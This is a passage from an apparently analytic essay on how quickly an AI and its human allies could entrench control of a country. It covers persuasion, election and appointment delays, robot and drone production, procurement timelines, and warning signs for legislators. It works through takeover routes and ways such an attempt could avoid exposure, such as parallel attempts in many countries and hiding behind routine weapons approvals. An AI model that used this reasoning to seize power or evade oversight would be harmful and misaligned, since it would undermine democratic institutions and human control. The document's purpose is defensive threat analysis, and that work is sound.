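An AI could change the half-life of persuasion more than any censor could. If repeated conversations keep people persuaded, which the persuasion experiments left open, the AI's allies may have no deadline for making its position hold by force.

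### What an AI would speed up

Forethought expects that a future AI system could do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. Its allies could have it draft a new constitution overnight, along with replies to every likely objection. The AI could write separately to each wavering legislator. It could also exercise powers that governments already have but lack the staff to use. For example, a tax office that can investigate anyone usually investigates few people. With cheap AI labor, it could search every opposition politician's records for an offense.

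An AI could not bring forward an election or make a judge's term end sooner. Bukele had to wait for a legislative election before he could capture El Salvador's top court. Hitler took 53 days to get from the chancellorship to the Enabling Act, and 34 of them went by before the election he had called. An AI might need only a minute to identify the right general to promote, but the post has to be vacant, and the general's subordinates need time to learn whether they can trust each other.

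These delays limit how much a clever adviser can help. Suppose turning influence into control takes 18 months, with six months spent on planning, drafting and persuading, and twelve spent waiting for an election and for posts to fall vacant. An AI that did the first part ten times faster would cut the total to 12.6 months, which is still longer than the 11 months of support in the example.

An AI that works in many countries could instead avoid the wait by choosing one where the ruling party has just won two thirds of the seats. It could also make many attempts. In the model, a five-year attempt escapes exposure about one time in twenty, but if an AI makes one attempt in each of 20 countries, the chance that at least one escapes is about 60 percent. This assumes that discovery in one country wouldn't alert the others, but it probably would.

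### How fast factories could build an automated force

Two of the three routes depend on automated forces, so their speed depends on how fast those forces can be built. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated current robot output and asked what the world could produce by the end of 2030 if demand suddenly became almost unlimited at the end of 2027.

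| Machine | Output in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Clearly achievable yearly rate, end of 2030 | More ambitious rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

Building new factories causes much of the delay. With unlimited money, a robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though a Western company could convert a car plant in six to ten months. The other bottleneck is the supply of precision gears for robots' joints, which currently limits world production to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year.

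Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes an AI that can do all human cognitive work and therefore operate machines. He used American government data on what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and found that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year. But the first doubling would take several years because the economy would start with hardly any robots. During that time, robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions.

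Binder answers the objection that some tasks will still need people by saying that workers freed from other tasks could do them. If people had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. He also argues that slow adoption could only delay the boom, and that a few years hardly matter when nobody knows whether such an AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for a forecast of economic growth, but a two-year delay would be decisive for allies whose support lasts 11 months.

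Davidson and MacAskill consider much faster growth in *When will AI transform the physical world?* They discuss the case for an economy that eventually doubles every week, after an early phase in which AI directs human workers, and whether authoritarian regimes would have an advantage in such a race. No economy has ever grown nearly that fast, so this rate is a poor basis for a time estimate.

A coup would not need millions of robots. Forethought points out that a few battalions can be enough, so an AI's allies might need the equivalent of 2,000 soldiers. Factories made about 80,000 four-legged robots in 2025, but these robots can't yet do a soldier's work, and armies have not replaced soldiers with them. Holding a whole country against strikes and protests would take far more machines, including some to do the strikers' jobs.

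### How fast armies adopt them

Ukraine shows how fast a country can expand drone production in a war for survival. It made 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. By mid-2026 President Zelensky was saying it could make 10 million a year, TechRadar reported.

The United States is trying to catch up and intends to field more than 200,000 AI-enabled attack drones by 2027 (War Department, *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*). The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group in fiscal 2027, compared with $225.9 million the year before (DefenseScoop). Despite the funding, the drone program has been delayed. Suppliers were supposed to deliver its first large orders within four and a half months, but after more than five they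 had delivered 13,440 of 22,320 drones (Roblin, 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). The likely cause was a shortage of parts made outside China, which US law requires. The Pentagon still planned to buy about 60,000 more drones from the winners of its next competition (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*).

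More complex weapons take much longer. The most expensive American programs now need over 12 years on average to deliver a usable capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), a yearly review by Congress's auditors. The Pentagon's faster path is supposed to take five years, but 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. A program to build a robot that can replace an infantry soldier would probably have to start with immature technology too.

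Drone numbers are also a poor measure of the force an AI could use to control a country. Many of these drones each need a pilot to steer them through a video link, so their users still need people who obey. Small attack drones can kill people, but they can't arrest a judge or guard a courthouse.

### A range for each route

These ranges assume that the attempt succeeds, so they don't show how likely success is.

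| Route | Start of the clock | Range | Assumptions at the fast end | Assumptions at the slow end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies command existing police and soldiers | The allies take national office | 2 months to 5 years | An emergency, and either a constitutional majority or loyal commanders | Another election to win, and posts to fill as they become vacant |
| Officials approve automated forces that obey the AI | Machines can do a soldier's work, and officials order them | 1 to 12 years | Wartime urgency, converted car plants and little testing | The current pace of major American weapons programs |
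| The AI persuades the people who command automated forces | Those forces are in service | Days to 2 years | One commander, who already wants to stay in power | Several commanders who consult different advisers |

If the AI's allies rely on existing police and soldiers, one to three years is a reasonable middle estimate for how long they would take to become hard to remove. Leaders in Germany, El Salvador, Hungary and Poland all took about that long to capture the army or the top court. Some attempts never finish, as Orbán's didn't in sixteen years. This range has the best evidence, though none of the cases involved an AI. It applies only to the allies' position and not to the AI's, since the allies could still switch the AI off.

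The estimate of how long it would take if the AI's allies are officials who approve automated forces applies real data on factories and procurement to machines that don't yet exist. Three to five years seems most likely, because Denain and Rivière allow about three years for a large increase in production and the Pentagon allows five for its faster programs. Nobody knows when that period will begin. A far more capable AI could design simpler weapons and shorten the testing, so it might take even less than the estimate's one-year minimum.

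This route may also be safer for the AI than it is in the model. Since approving weapons is normal work for officials, there may be little to expose until the machines disobey. If the monthly risk of exposure were 0.5 percent instead of 5 percent, a five-year attempt would have a 74 percent chance of staying hidden.

The range for persuading commanders is a guess, because the persuasion experiments did not involve unlawful orders. Once a commander agrees, machines could occupy a parliament within hours, but the AI might take much longer to gain control of the machines itself, or might never do so. For now, this route is also slower than its range suggests, because the range leaves out the wait for automated forces to enter service.

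### Signs that would leave time to act

Forethought notes that building a private army today is slow and happens in plain view. It expects AI to make this faster and easier to hide, so the best warning signs are those that appear before the army's machines do.

- Most ministers, senior officers or leading legislators take advice from one AI system, and their offices stop paying for alternatives.
- The government exempts an AI's data centers from inspections or court orders, or posts guards there who answer to a single minister.
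- Officials who question the AI lose their jobs, or commanders change outside the normal rotation.
- The legislature loses its power to investigate the executive, or the election body loses its independence. In Sato and colleagues' data, both tended to fall relatively early where democracy broke down.
- Independent newspapers and polling firms close or pass to friendly owners. CIMA, which studies independent media around the world, finds that this is often gradual and that early intervention is critical.
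- The armed forces start buying machines for use at home. Of the more than 25,000 systems the Pentagon delivered to its Middle East command in 2026, over 24,000 were defenses against drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). A similar order of armed ground robots for the capital would be much more worrying.
- Car plants convert to robot production without an obvious civilian customer, or orders for precision gears jump. This could leave six to ten months before the first robots appear.
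- One headquarters takes over most autonomous weapons. In April 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth told Congress that the Pentagon would soon announce a command for autonomous warfare, MeriTalk reported. That is a normal way to organize a new kind of force, but it may also reduce the number of officers an AI would have to persuade.

Most of these signs usually have innocent causes. Suppose that one government in 100 is undergoing conversion, and that a given sign appears in 80 percent of those governments and 10 percent of the others. A government that shows the sign then has about a 7 percent chance of undergoing conversion. The chance rises to 39 percent with two independent signs and 84 percent with three.

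If legislators wait for three signs, they may no longer have the power to act. They could respond to the first with measures that do little harm if it turns out to be a false alarm, such as holding a public hearing, contracting a second AI supplier, or testing whether engineers can still switch the system off. They could reserve stronger measures, such as suspending the AI or removing a minister, for when several signs appear together.
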